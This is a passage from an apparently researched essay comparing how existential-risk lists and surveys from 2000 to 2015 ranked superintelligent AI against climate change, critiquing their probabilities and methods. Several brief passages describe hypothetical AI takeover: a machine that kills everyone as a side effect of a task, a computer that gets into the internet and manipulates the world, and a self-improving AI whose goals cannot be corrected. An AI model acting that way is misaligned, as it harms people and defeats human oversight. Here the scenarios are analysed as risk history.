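He says one could calculate such a figure by giving each disaster a probability, adding the probabilities and subtracting the sum from one to get the chance of success. But he doesn't do this, and he calls the 25% his subjective opinion. Bracewell had complained about the same omission in Leslie's book.

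Bostrom's figure is close to Leslie's 30% but measures something different. Leslie estimated the chance of extinction within five centuries. Bostrom sets no time limit and counts crunches, shrieks and whimpers as well as bangs, so his figure includes futures in which billions of people are alive and some of them are content.

He supports the figure with indirect arguments, such as the absence of signs of life elsewhere in the universe. At least one step between a barren planet and a civilisation that spreads across space must be very improbable. If that step is still ahead of us, our prospects are poor. Bostrom thinks it may well be behind us, for example in the origin of life, so he draws no strong conclusion. This kind of argument bears on the total risk but gives little help in ranking the causes.

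### Good-story bias

One of the indirect arguments is relevant to the order of the list. Bostrom suspects that people judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels. If so, they will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories. Many films show heroes fighting off monsters or robots, but few show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning and with nobody to take its place, although that may be much more probable. He calls this the good-story bias and suggests that people who recognise it should give more weight to boring scenarios and less to exciting ones.

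Whether this bias counts against AI depends on the scenario. Films have made familiar a war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, and Bostrom thinks the chance of humanity dying that way is extremely small. In his own fourth bang, a machine kills everyone as a side effect of a dull task before anyone can fight back, which leaves little story to tell. Correcting for the bias should make the robot war seem less likely and might make this second scenario seem more likely. People who treat both as a single "AI" threat could misjudge the second, either believing it because films have made it familiar or dismissing it because they have rightly stopped believing the films.

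Good-story bias would lead people to underrate a long decline in a hotter world, which makes an even less exciting story. Beard and Torres discuss a distinction between "sexy" and "unsexy" risks drawn by Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher in philosophy and public policy. Sexy risks strike suddenly, come from impressive technology and fit neatly into one academic discipline. Unsexy risks build up gradually, have complex causes and come from the ordinary ways people make a living and raise families. Her examples of unsexy risks include soil erosion, overfishing and overpopulation, and climate change has much the same features.

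The bias does less to explain Bostrom's treatment of runaway global warming, his eleventh bang, because the loss of the oceans would be a dramatic event. He had already removed slower warming from the list on the ground that humanity could endure it. The bias may have made that decision easier to accept, but it was not his stated reason.

The first and fifth bangs, in which a villain releases a swarm of robots or a lunatic releases a virus, would make the best thrillers. If the bias affected Bostrom's own ranking, it probably affected where he placed these two. He and his colleagues were susceptible to it. Beard and Torres write that early reading of speculative fiction strongly influenced many scholars in the field.

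No one can say how large a correction this calls for. Bostrom found the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. For instance, three quarters of motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, but he warned against applying such findings about personal risks to human extinction. If a belief comes from a film, that is a reason to look for better evidence, which may support the belief.

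### The transhumanist origins

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper and call the work that grew out of it the first of three waves. They trace this wave to two ethical commitments, total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism aims at the greatest possible sum of well-being and so favours creating more people with good lives. Transhumanism adds that those lives could be far better than any human life so far.

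Together, these commitments imply that the future is enormously valuable. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom estimated that 10^23 biological humans per century could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. On this view, anything that could prevent such a future matters most.

These commitments also help explain what is on the list. Transhumanists were counting on nanotechnology, genetic engineering and machine intelligence to carry humanity beyond its limits. According to Beard and Torres, transhumanists' interest in the benefits of these technologies gradually made them aware of the dangers. The resulting field concentrated on a few technological risks. Its writers traced each disaster from one main cause to its effects, a method that works only when the disaster can happen in just a few ways. The method suits an engineered virus better than climate change, which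 could do its damage through harvests, migration and war at once.

Beard and Torres also complain that Bostrom dropped Leslie's interest in ideas that might make people want humanity to end. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom mentions suicidal regimes, terrorists, Schopenhauer and a movement that encourages people to stop having children. But he gives none of them an entry on his list, and he writes much more about what a weapon could do than about who would use it.

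In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue more broadly that the dominant approach to existential risk defines it by the loss of a very large amount of value, not by human extinction, and that most people do not hold the values in question.

The crunches, shrieks and whimpers are open to a serious objection, because they count as disasters only if losing a posthuman future is a catastrophe. If people lived well for a million years but never became posthuman, Bostrom would call it a crunch. He imagines this could happen if a religious or ecological movement took over the world and permanently halted technological progress. An environmentalist might think such a government had saved humanity. Anyone who does not see the loss of a posthuman future as a catastrophe would remove these cases, which would lower Bostrom's 25% figure by some unknown amount.

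The objection is much weaker against the order of the bangs. Whether a badly programmed superintelligence would kill everyone and whether greenhouse gases could boil the oceans are questions of fact, and the answers are the same for transhumanists and everyone else. Beard and Torres themselves say that the first wave's commitments do not necessarily undermine the truth of its claims. Someone could reject the idea of posthumanity and still agree that superintelligence is more likely than climate change to cause extinction.

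But the origins did affect how carefully Bostrom examined each threat. He gave nanotechnology two of the eleven entries, cited technical work on it and had comments from people who wrote about it. Runaway warming and natural disease were the only bangs for which he cited nothing. None of the paper's 104 references is a work of climate science, and the closest is Leslie's book, in which he worries about methane. Ranking runaway warming last may still have been right, but Bostrom supported it only with a comparison to Venus and a hope that technology would arrive in time.

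## Lists for general readers, 2000 to 2005

Bostrom's first audience already took machine intelligence seriously. In the same years, general readers could read about superintelligence and climate change in lists by journalists, an astronomer and a judge, who relied mostly on other people's expertise.

Some of the period's worry about robots came from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Wired magazine's April 2000 cover story. Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the article. According to Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

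### Discover's twenty ways

Six months after Joy's essay, the American science magazine Discover published Corey Powell's *20 Ways the World Could End* (2000), which put global warming ninth and a takeover by robots sixteenth. The numbers run consecutively through four groups of causes and are not a ranking.

| Numbers | Group | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Natural disasters | Asteroid impact; gamma-ray burst; collapse of the vacuum; rogue black holes; giant solar flares; reversal of the Earth's magnetic field; vast lava eruptions; global epidemics |
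| 9–14 | Human-triggered disasters | Global warming; ecosystem collapse; biotech disaster; particle accelerator mishap; nanotechnology disaster; environmental toxins |
| 15–17 | Willful self-destruction | Global war; robots take over; mass insanity |
| 18–20 | A greater force directed against us | Alien invasion; divine intervention; someone wakes up and it was all a dream |

The numbers do not rank the threats by danger. Rogue black holes are listed eleven places above nuclear war, and global warming is ninth because it is the first item in the second group.

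Powell's view of the two threats is clearer from the tone of the entries. He described global warming soberly, in a single numbered paragraph that moved from expected warming to a runaway greenhouse effect. Warming could flood cities and ruin harvests. It could also spread tropical diseases and crop diseases, and so bring famine. Finally, it could reinforce itself. More water would evaporate, the vapour would trap more heat, and the heat would drive carbon dioxide out of the rocks, until the Earth resembled Venus, at 900 °F (about 480 °C). Powell thought it would probably take a lot of warming to start this, but wrote that scientists had "no clue" where the tipping point was.

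He sums up the robot takeover in a sentence and adds, "Yawn." It had been promised in films and comic books for decades, and there were still no smart robots. He reports Hans Moravec's prediction that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and Marvin Minsky's that people would copy their minds into machines. He compares such hopes to the excitement over virtual reality around 1989, which faded once people tried the headsets.

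Powell's joke is a fair point about timing, since enthusiasts had often been wrong about dates, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligent machine would do if someone built one. Powell never considers a machine with badly chosen goals. The closest he comes to describing a danger is a merger of people and machines, which he says might be the end of humanity or its next stage, depending on your point of view. He cites Joy only on nanotechnology. He cites John Leslie, whose catalogue journalists were by then using as a source, on biological weapons designed to attack one ethnic group.

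Two years later, Irwin (2002) published a similar survey without numbers, *A million and one means to the end*, in the Times Higher Education Supplement. She took the robots more seriously and said that machines smarter than us might dominate us, wipe us out or merge with us. She discussed environmental damage in general, as the latest version of an old story about moral decline, and did not mention global warming.

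Much of the rest of the article follows Discover closely. Both articles cite Moravec on robots, Jeremy Rifkin on superweeds and Bradley Schaefer on solar flares, and they share a nearly identical sentence about gamma-ray bursts. When several popular lists name the same threats, it may be only because their writers read one another.

### Martin Rees's even odds

Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. In it he puts the odds of today's civilisation surviving the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". Reviewers quoted this passage more than any other, and *End of the world?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reprints it.

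The sentence is about civilisation, and Rees meant something well short of extinction. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, he said he saw a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. When the interviewer called a 50% chance of survival horrendous, Rees replied that he meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. Eleven years after the book, Rees (2014) repeated in *The world in 2050 and beyond* that he had not thought we would wipe ourselves out, only that we would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks.

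Many readers nevertheless took the figure for an estimate of extinction. The blurb on the bookseller QBD's page, *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gives "our species" a 50/50 chance of surviving the century. Fifteen years after the book came out, Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* said it gave humanity only a marginal chance.

The publishers had encouraged this. Rees had called the book *Our Final Century?*, but he says his British publisher deleted the question mark. The American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour* because, Rees joked, Americans seek instant gratification. In a sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell (2003) pointed out that the British subtitle was "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". Anyone who read only the cover would have thought Rees gave humanity even odds.

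Rees was partly responsible too. Just after the fifty-fifty sentence, he warned that technology might also foreclose life's human and posthuman future. That would be an existential catastrophe, but he gave no odds for it.

Rees, Leslie and Bostrom estimated the chances of different outcomes, so their figures are not directly comparable. Rees's 50% is for a global catastrophe, Leslie's 30% is for extinction, and Bostrom's "at least 25%" is for existential disaster. If one in fifty (an invented figure) of the catastrophes Rees feared went on to kill everyone, his 50% would imply a 1% risk of extinction this century from that source, and he would be the most optimistic of the three.

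The figure is also too rough to rely on heavily. Turney (2003), reviewing Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* for the Independent, called the figure eye-catching but "pretty much guesswork". Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, distinguish probabilities used to allocate money from those used to draw attention to a problem. The second kind needs less accuracy, but people can easily misapply it by treating it as the first. Rees said he was writing as a "generally concerned scientist", so his figure seems to be the second kind.

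### What Rees said about climate and machines

According to Turney, Rees was alarmed by "bio-error or bio-terror" more than by any other threat, including climate change and superintelligence, and had bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered germs would kill a million people by 2020. Rees thought technology was giving small groups, and eventually individuals, destructive power that only governments had held before. In *Our final hour* (2003), the American edition of his book, the chapter "Post-2000 threats: terror and error" comes well before "Human threats to Earth", an order that fits these concerns.

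Rees's book included super-intelligent robots among the threats, alongside genetically modified organisms and nanotechnology. His newspaper summary of the argument, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees 2003), did not present the robots as a danger. It described "exotic machines" as one means by which life from Earth might spread through the galaxy, and the rise in carbon dioxide as one of several sudden changes that aliens watching the Earth would notice. The people Rees feared in the article were fanatics and embittered loners with engineered viruses. He told Vision that information technology was benign because it let people live better without using more raw materials.

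By 2014 he was saying more about both threats. He called climate change long-term and insidious. He said that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself cause only 1.2 °C of warming, but that water vapour and clouds could amplify this by an unknown amount. He saw little risk of a climate catastrophe before 2050. If emissions kept rising unchecked, he feared drastic changes later in the century, and perhaps the start of an irreversible melting of Greenland and Antarctica that would eventually raise the sea by many metres. He did not suggest that such extreme climate change would kill everyone.

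Rees asked whether robots would stay docile. He imagined a computer that got into the internet, manipulated the rest of the world and treated people as an encumbrance, with goals that had nothing to do with human wishes. The harm from such a machine has no obvious upper limit, but Rees did not estimate how likely it was and warned that scientists have a "rotten record" as forecasters. He also complained that the dangers of new technology, unlike climate change, were still under-discussed. That complaint does not imply that he considered machines a larger threat than climate change.

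### Richard Posner's sums

In the same lecture, Rees said that one can calculate a fair insurance premium against asteroids by multiplying the probability of an impact by the damage, and he put the premium at a billion dollars a year. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, had based his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) on this kind of reasoning.

Posner sorted disasters into four categories: natural events, scientific accidents, side effects of useful activity, and deliberate attacks. Parson (2007) writes in *The Big One*, a review in the Journal of Economic Literature, that Posner quickly dismissed most candidates and kept one from each category: asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism.

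One of the threats Posner dismissed was superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people, because it would take decades of scientific progress to make them a real threat. This is a weak reason for leaving them out of a cost-benefit analysis. Such analyses normally discount distant losses rather than ignore them, and at 3% a year, the rate Posner used elsewhere, a loss fifty years away still counts for 23% of its full value. He also kept climate change on the list, although its worst effects were decades away too. He could have defended the difference by saying that greenhouse gases were already in the air, while nobody knew how to build the machines.

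Posner's main tool was what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. Usually an analyst starts with the probability of a disaster and works out how much to spend on preventing it. For most of his disasters Posner had no reliable probability, so he worked backwards:

1. Estimate the loss in dollars if the disaster happens.
2. Find out how much is spent each year to prevent it.
3. Divide the spending by the loss. The result is the yearly probability at which that level of spending would make sense.
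4. Compare it with the best available estimate of the real probability. If the real one is much higher, society is spending too little.

His sums for asteroids show how it works. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the risk.

| | Asteroid 10 km across | Asteroid 2 km across |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths counted | 12 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Value of each life | $50,000 | $2 million |
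| Loss | $600 trillion | $3,000 trillion |
| Yearly probability implied by spending $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 750 million |
| Estimated yearly probability | About 1 in 50–100 million | About 1 in 250,000 |

The spending is about right for the larger asteroid, but the real probability for the smaller one is 3,000 times the probability implied by the spending, so Posner concluded that governments should do more. Parson finds this argument persuasive.

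Oddly, in the table the death of everyone on Earth costs a fifth as much as the death of a quarter of them, because Posner drastically cuts the value of a life when the yearly risk is below one in a million. Parson finds none of his three reasons for this "remotely persuasive". At $2 million a life, the larger asteroid would cost $24,000 trillion, eight times as much as the smaller one.

Posner also chose the figure of 12 billion deaths. About six billion people were alive at the time, and he doubled that number to allow for future people who would never live. Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives would make the loss about 800,000 times as large, and Posner's method doesn't determine which figure to use.

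Parson's more general objection to step 4 is that dividing total spending by total loss gives the right answer only if money reduces the risk in one particular way. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the disaster, and if a small sum would remove the risk, there is no need to spend more.

Small changes to the inputs could also reverse the results. The accelerator disaster that Posner considered would start with a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that might convert everything it touched and reduce the Earth to a dense ball about 100 metres across. With a yearly probability of one in ten million, Posner's figures put the net value of running a collider at Brookhaven, New York, at minus $100 million. With a bound of one in 500 million, from a team at the European laboratory CERN, the risk costs only about $10 million and the collider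 is worth running. Estimates too uncertain to show whether one machine should run would have been even less useful for superintelligence, for which Posner had neither a probability nor a level of spending.

### Whether climate change belonged in Posner's book

Posner thought the warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C that scientists then projected for 2100 was too small to justify the cost of stopping it. He worried instead about abrupt changes, such as the loss of the great ice sheets, a shutdown of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, or runaway heating driven by natural stores of greenhouse gas. But in his calculations, he represented all of these as a permanent 20% cut in economic output.

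He put the loss for the United States at $67 trillion. Compared with current spending, this implied a one in 39,000 chance of the disaster each year. Parson added the omitted research on energy technology to the spending figure and moved the disaster a few decades into the future, which raised the implied probability to about one in 10,000 a year, or 1% a century. He judged from the evidence that the real probability was between 0.1% and several percent for the century. Depending on the true figure, spending might have been about right or up to ten times too low.

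Losing a fifth of output would be terrible, but it wouldn't end civilisation, and Parson wondered how it had passed Posner's test for a catastrophe. Most scientific discussion of abrupt climate change was about events on this scale, such as droughts lasting decades. Parson wrote that, by Posner's test, climate change should not have been in the book.

Parson then reversed himself. He argued that the other entries were on the list because of outcomes with a tiny probability, and that it was hard to be certain enough to rule out a frozen planet or a "Venusian inferno". Official climate assessments concentrated on central estimates and barely discussed the extremes, and scientists who did discuss them could damage their careers. Parson suspected that a climate expert would admit over a beer that such outcomes were possible, though not the most important part of the risk.

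Both of Parson's answers are right because they are about different events. A 20% loss of output from climate change is fairly likely but falls below the threshold. Warming that made Earth like Venus would be far above the threshold, but it is extremely unlikely, if it is possible at all. Posner listed climate change because of the severity of the Venus scenario, but based his calculations on something like the 20% loss.

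Parson called the book as a whole "a mess of facts and ideas" and said that Posner sketched its common framework thinly and kept abandoning it. He still thought Posner had shown that these risks deserved more attention than they were getting. He also suggested setting a clearer threshold for a global catastrophe, at the destruction of advanced civilisation, whether or not some "hungry bands" survived.

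### The Guardian's two scores

On 14 April 2005, the Guardian published a list of ten threats. It rated the likelihood of each over the next 70 years and scored its danger from 1 to 10. Climate change and robots were both rated "high" for likelihood, with danger scores of 6 and 8 respectively.

Readers can rank the threats by likelihood, by danger or by a combination of the two. Climate change and robots are both rated "high" for likelihood, but robots score 8 for danger and climate change scores 6. These scores don't establish that robots are worse overall, because "high" covers a range of probabilities. If it meant 90% for climate change and 60% for robots (both invented figures), multiplying likelihood by danger would give 5.4 for climate change and 4.8 for robots. That calculation also assumes that a threat scoring 8 is only a third worse than one scoring 6. The gap is much larger if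 the last few points on the scale separate a damaged civilisation from an extinct one.

The bigger problem is that the scores depend on which climate event is scored. The Guardian scored warming of more than 2 °C. This was well inside the range scientists were projecting, so a "high" likelihood was reasonable. A danger score in the middle of the scale was also reasonable, because people could survive that warming. Both scores would have been different for a runaway greenhouse effect. In the next table, the first and last rows show the Guardian's scores, and the scores in the middle two are illustrative.

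| Event | Likelihood over 70 years | Danger | Compared with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming above 2 °C | High | 6 | Level on likelihood, lower on danger |
| Extreme climate change | Lower | 7 or 8 | Lower on likelihood, about level on danger |
| Runaway greenhouse effect | Extremely low, perhaps zero | 10 | Lower on likelihood, higher on danger |
| Robots | High | 8 | |

Climate change moves from below robots to above them on danger, and from level with them to far below them on likelihood, although no one's beliefs about the climate have changed. The direction of these shifts follows from how the events are defined. A planet must warm by 2 °C before runaway warming can strip it of its oceans, so the runaway can't be more likely than the milder event, and it is more dangerous. Similarly, someone may well build a superintelligent robot that never harms anyone, so "superintelligent robots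 exist" is more likely than "robots take over", and less dangerous.

Threats can rank very differently by probability and by destructiveness, as they do in Scientific American's *Laying Odds on the Apocalypse* (September 2010). It gave each of its eight threats a probability and a "destruction ranking" from 1 (local chaos) to 10 (the end of the universe), based on experts' opinions. It had no entry for AI. The probabilities cover periods from ten years to a trillion years, so the table converts them to probabilities per century, on the rough assumption that each risk stays constant.

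| Threat | Published odds | Chance in 100 years | Order by chance | Destruction | Order by destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killer pandemic | 1 in 2 in 30 years | 90% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Runaway global warming | 1 in 2 in 200 years | 29% | 2= | 3 | 7 |
| Solar superstorm | 1 in 20 in 15 years | 29% | 2= | 2 | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 30 in 10 years | 29% | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 100 in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
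| Giant asteroid | 1 in 1 million in 100 years | 0.0001% | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 1 in 15 in 100 million years | 0.000007% | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| A new universe bubbling up inside ours | 1 in 1 billion in 1 trillion years | Practically zero | 8 | 10 | 1 |

The magazine's ranking by destruction nearly reverses its ranking by chance. Warming is joint second by chance and second to last by destruction. The magazine used the misleading name "runaway global warming" for the melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, which would raise the sea by about 12 metres and drive hundreds of millions of people from their homes. Bostrom had used the same term in 2002 for a process like the one on Venus, and ranked it last of his eleven threats by likelihood. The two lists use the term for different things, which is why they seem to disagree completely about it.

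Scoring danger separately from likelihood at least lets readers see both. Rowe and Beard point out that ranking by danger alone does not work, because it ignores how likely each disaster is and cannot separate two threats that would both kill everyone. The Guardian's "high" described the chance of 2 °C of warming, not the chance that such warming would lead to human extinction, so it cannot show where climate change belongs in a ranking by the chance of extinction.

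## Lists with probabilities, 2008 to 2015

Readers could not tell from the Guardian's scores how likely any threat was to end humanity. From 2008, some compilers gave each threat a probability as a percentage. A much-quoted figure for human extinction is slightly older and comes from economists who were not ranking threats.

### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern and his team published the Stern Review, a report to the British government on the economics of climate change. Cutting emissions costs money now and brings most of its benefits much later, so the team had to decide how much a future benefit should count today. Economists do this with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Stern refused on ethical grounds to count people for less merely because they would be born later. The one reason he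 accepted for discounting their welfare was that they might never exist, so he assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would die out from any cause.

At that rate, 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90.5% chance (0.999^100) of surviving a century and a 9.5% chance of going extinct. The chance of extinction over five centuries is 39%, somewhat higher than the 30% in John Leslie's book. Over 10,000 years, roughly the age of farming, the chance of survival falls to about one in 22,000. Few people would defend that last figure as a forecast. The constant rate was useful for discounting future benefits, which could otherwise add up to infinity if the future were endless.

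The 9.5% is therefore not an estimate of the danger from climate change. A higher extinction rate would have weakened Stern's case for cutting emissions, because future people would have been less likely to exist and benefit. Welfare a century from now counts for 90% as much as welfare today if the extinction rate is 0.1% a year, but 37% as much if the rate is 1%.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, with sessions on subjects including nuclear terrorism, supernovae, nanotechnology and climate change. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of the participants, who gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity. Respondents were mainly academics who studied one or more of the risks.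 Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people responded.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
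| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

For most causes, the median estimate is much lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. It falls from 10% to 1% for nuclear war and from 5% to 0.05% for a natural pandemic. For superintelligent AI, it is 5% for both. Respondents seem to have thought that a machine capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone else too. This fits Bostrom's example of the pi machine, which would have no reason to stop partway.

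The median answers to the two questions may come from different people, so dividing 5% by 5% doesn't show that respondents thought extinction was certain once AI had killed a billion people. Here are three invented respondents.

| | AI kills at least 1 billion | AI causes extinction | Chance of extinction if a billion die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Respondent B | 5% | 5% | 100% |
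| Respondent C | 40% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 12.5% |

Both medians are 5%, yet two of the three respondents think humanity would probably survive. The real respondents may have agreed with B, but no one can tell without seeing each person's pair of answers.

The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, while the median for all causes is 19%. The 1.4-point difference does not measure the risk from threats that Sandberg and Bostrom left out, because the listed threats overlap (nuclear wars are also wars) and the medians of several parts need not add up to the median of the whole.

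Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had excluded blank answers, though some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero. Counting those blanks as zeros would have lowered the medians or left them unchanged. Sandberg and Bostrom also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger a higher total probability when its parts are named separately, and of the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also take such dangers more seriously than other experts do.

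Better methods were available. The day after the conference, many of the same people attended a workshop on government policy. Its recommendations, listed in Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), included prediction markets and the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published probability claims and also recommended wider use of Delphi. They complained that researchers often cite badly made estimates when sounder ones exist. The 2008 medians are still useful as a record of what one group believed, and far more people answered similar questions in later surveys.

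### The missing row

The survey does not list climate change. Sandberg and Bostrom give no reason, saying only that they did not mean to include all the biggest risks. They invited respondents to add others, and several suggested climate-induced disasters. The survey also leaves out asteroids, a well-known risk.

Sandberg's blog post about the week, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (24 July 2008), shows how people at the conference saw the subject. He wrote that the greatest existential concerns seemed to be biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons, superintelligence and disasters nobody had thought of. He described climate change as a slow problem that increased various other risks but was itself far "milder" than most of the disasters under discussion. He did not entirely discount radical changes in the climate, but didn't think them "terribly likely". These views may explain the missing row, which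 he doesn't mention.

The questions would also have suited climate change badly, because respondents had to estimate how many people each cause would kill, and warming kills largely through hunger, disease and conflict. Someone who expected a hotter world to cause a great war could have entered the deaths under war. At the policy workshop, participants discussed the flooding of almost all of Bangladesh and the upheaval that mass migration could cause in neighbouring countries. Whether the resulting deaths count as climate deaths depends on how far back one traces their cause.

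Climate change has no rank in the survey because it has no row. Its absence shows at most that the organisers did not think a question about it was essential.

### Two chapters in one book

The conference coincided with the launch of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which gives each threat a chapter. David Frame and Myles Allen, climate scientists at Oxford, wrote the climate chapter. They noted that the press covered climate change more than any other environmental issue, although pandemics and asteroid strikes might do much more harm. Scientists had not narrowed the range of warming to expect from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so unusually severe warming remained possible. But Frame and Allen were wary of public talk of catastrophe and gave no probability of human extinction.

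Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work Bostrom had cited in 2002, wrote the chapter on AI. He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might pass human ability very quickly. Like Bostrom, he thought it could kill people without hating them. He treated extinction as a real possibility, though he too gave no probability for it. He thought the machine's makers might get no second chance to correct its goals, but that a machine with the right goals could help humanity survive other threats.

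A reader of both chapters would probably rank AI above climate change as a cause of extinction, but the chapters use different kinds of evidence. Frame and Allen used measurements and models of a process already under way, while Yudkowsky reasoned about a machine nobody had built. He could therefore show how it might kill everyone, but not how often such projects go wrong.

### Twelve risks with "infinite" impact

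The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) gave probabilities for both threats in one table. The financier László Szombatfalvy had set up the foundation in Sweden. Its project manager, Dennis Pamlin, wrote the report with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute.

Pamlin and Armstrong searched the academic literature for threats that might have an "infinite" impact, meaning either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. They kept only threats that people could do something about, which excluded nearby gamma-ray bursts. They compared the result with the priorities of leading organisations and held two workshops, one with risk experts in Oxford and one with financial experts in London. The workshops removed nothing and added one entry, global system collapse.

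The choice of search terms could affect the results. The bibliography's compilers noticed that researchers on AI used the phrase "existential risk" heavily, while researchers on environmental threats rarely did. The compilers also searched for several other phrases and found "global catastrophe" the most productive.

Pamlin said he was surprised that nobody had compiled such a list before, according to an article on the site Madan. Bostrom's 2002 list had covered much the same outcomes, but without a probability for each threat. Pamlin and Armstrong gave each threat two probabilities, one for each of two levels of harm. The lower level, which they called the infinite threshold, is a disaster that could set off a chain of events ending in an infinite impact. For pandemics, they had in mind two billion deaths or more.

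| Risk | Reaching the threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | No estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
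| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |

The figures cover 100 years unless the table gives another period. Pamlin and Armstrong found no estimates for the remaining two entries, global system collapse and bad global governance. If an impact is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk, so all twelve threats tie on risk and can be ranked only by probability.

IBTimes UK ranked the threats differently, reporting that climate change and nuclear war were "topping the list", apparently because those two were listed first. Pamlin and Armstrong had grouped the threats by type, starting with those that already existed.

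Their climate entry is clearer than most. It covers warming of perhaps 4 °C or even 6 °C, driven by feedbacks such as the release of methane from thawing ground. Poor countries might become uninhabitable at the top of that range, and famine, migration and war might bring down civilisation elsewhere. The two probabilities imply that if warming reached the threshold, there would be one chance in 500 that it led to an infinite impact. (Division is legitimate here because each figure is a single estimate, not a median of many people's answers.)

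Pamlin and Armstrong estimated the risk from climate change over 200 years because the planet responds slowly to emissions. If the risk were the same in each century, the chance of an infinite impact from climate change would be about 0.005% per century, the same as for nuclear war and half that for synthetic biology. If most of the risk fell in the second century, the chance in the first would be below 0.005%.

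The origin of the 0.01% is unclear. The sources Pamlin and Armstrong cite for their climate estimates cover emissions, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the effects of large temperature rises. These help to estimate how hot the world may get, but the chapter on probabilities does not show the steps from heat to permanent collapse. Pamlin and Armstrong called all their figures placeholders and hoped that others would improve them.

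### What 0 to 10% means

Pamlin and Armstrong gave AI the same range at both levels because they considered the danger close to all or nothing. They wrote that most experts assumed an AI able to cause a disaster at the threshold level could also cause an infinite impact. They called extremely intelligent AI a unique risk because they thought extinction was more likely than any lesser harm. Respondents to the 2008 survey may have held the same belief, given the equal medians.

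The range is so wide that AI could come anywhere in the table. At zero, it would rank below supervolcanoes. At 10%, it would be 100 times as likely to have an infinite impact as the next entry, and 1,000 times as likely as climate change. The midpoint of 5% is not a best estimate, because the range came without any claim that values in the middle were more probable than those at the ends.

Even so, a reader who accepts their climate figure would need to be very confident that the risk from AI is low to rank it below climate change. A reader who sees a 99% chance that the right figure for AI is zero and a 1% chance that it is 10% would have an overall estimate of 0.1%, ten times their figure for climate change.

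That argument gives weight to the top of the range, which is weakly supported. Pamlin and Armstrong cite two sources for it, the 2008 survey and a 2013 blog post by Alexander Kruel, including the readers' comments. Their table therefore does not independently confirm the survey. They admit that the only existing estimates came from a small group, many of them "people with a passion for AI".

They also stated the main objection to giving AI any figure, which was that nobody could describe a working superintelligence in detail, let alone the steps from the computers of 2015 to a machine that could end civilisation. Other critics thought the subject premature. In March 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

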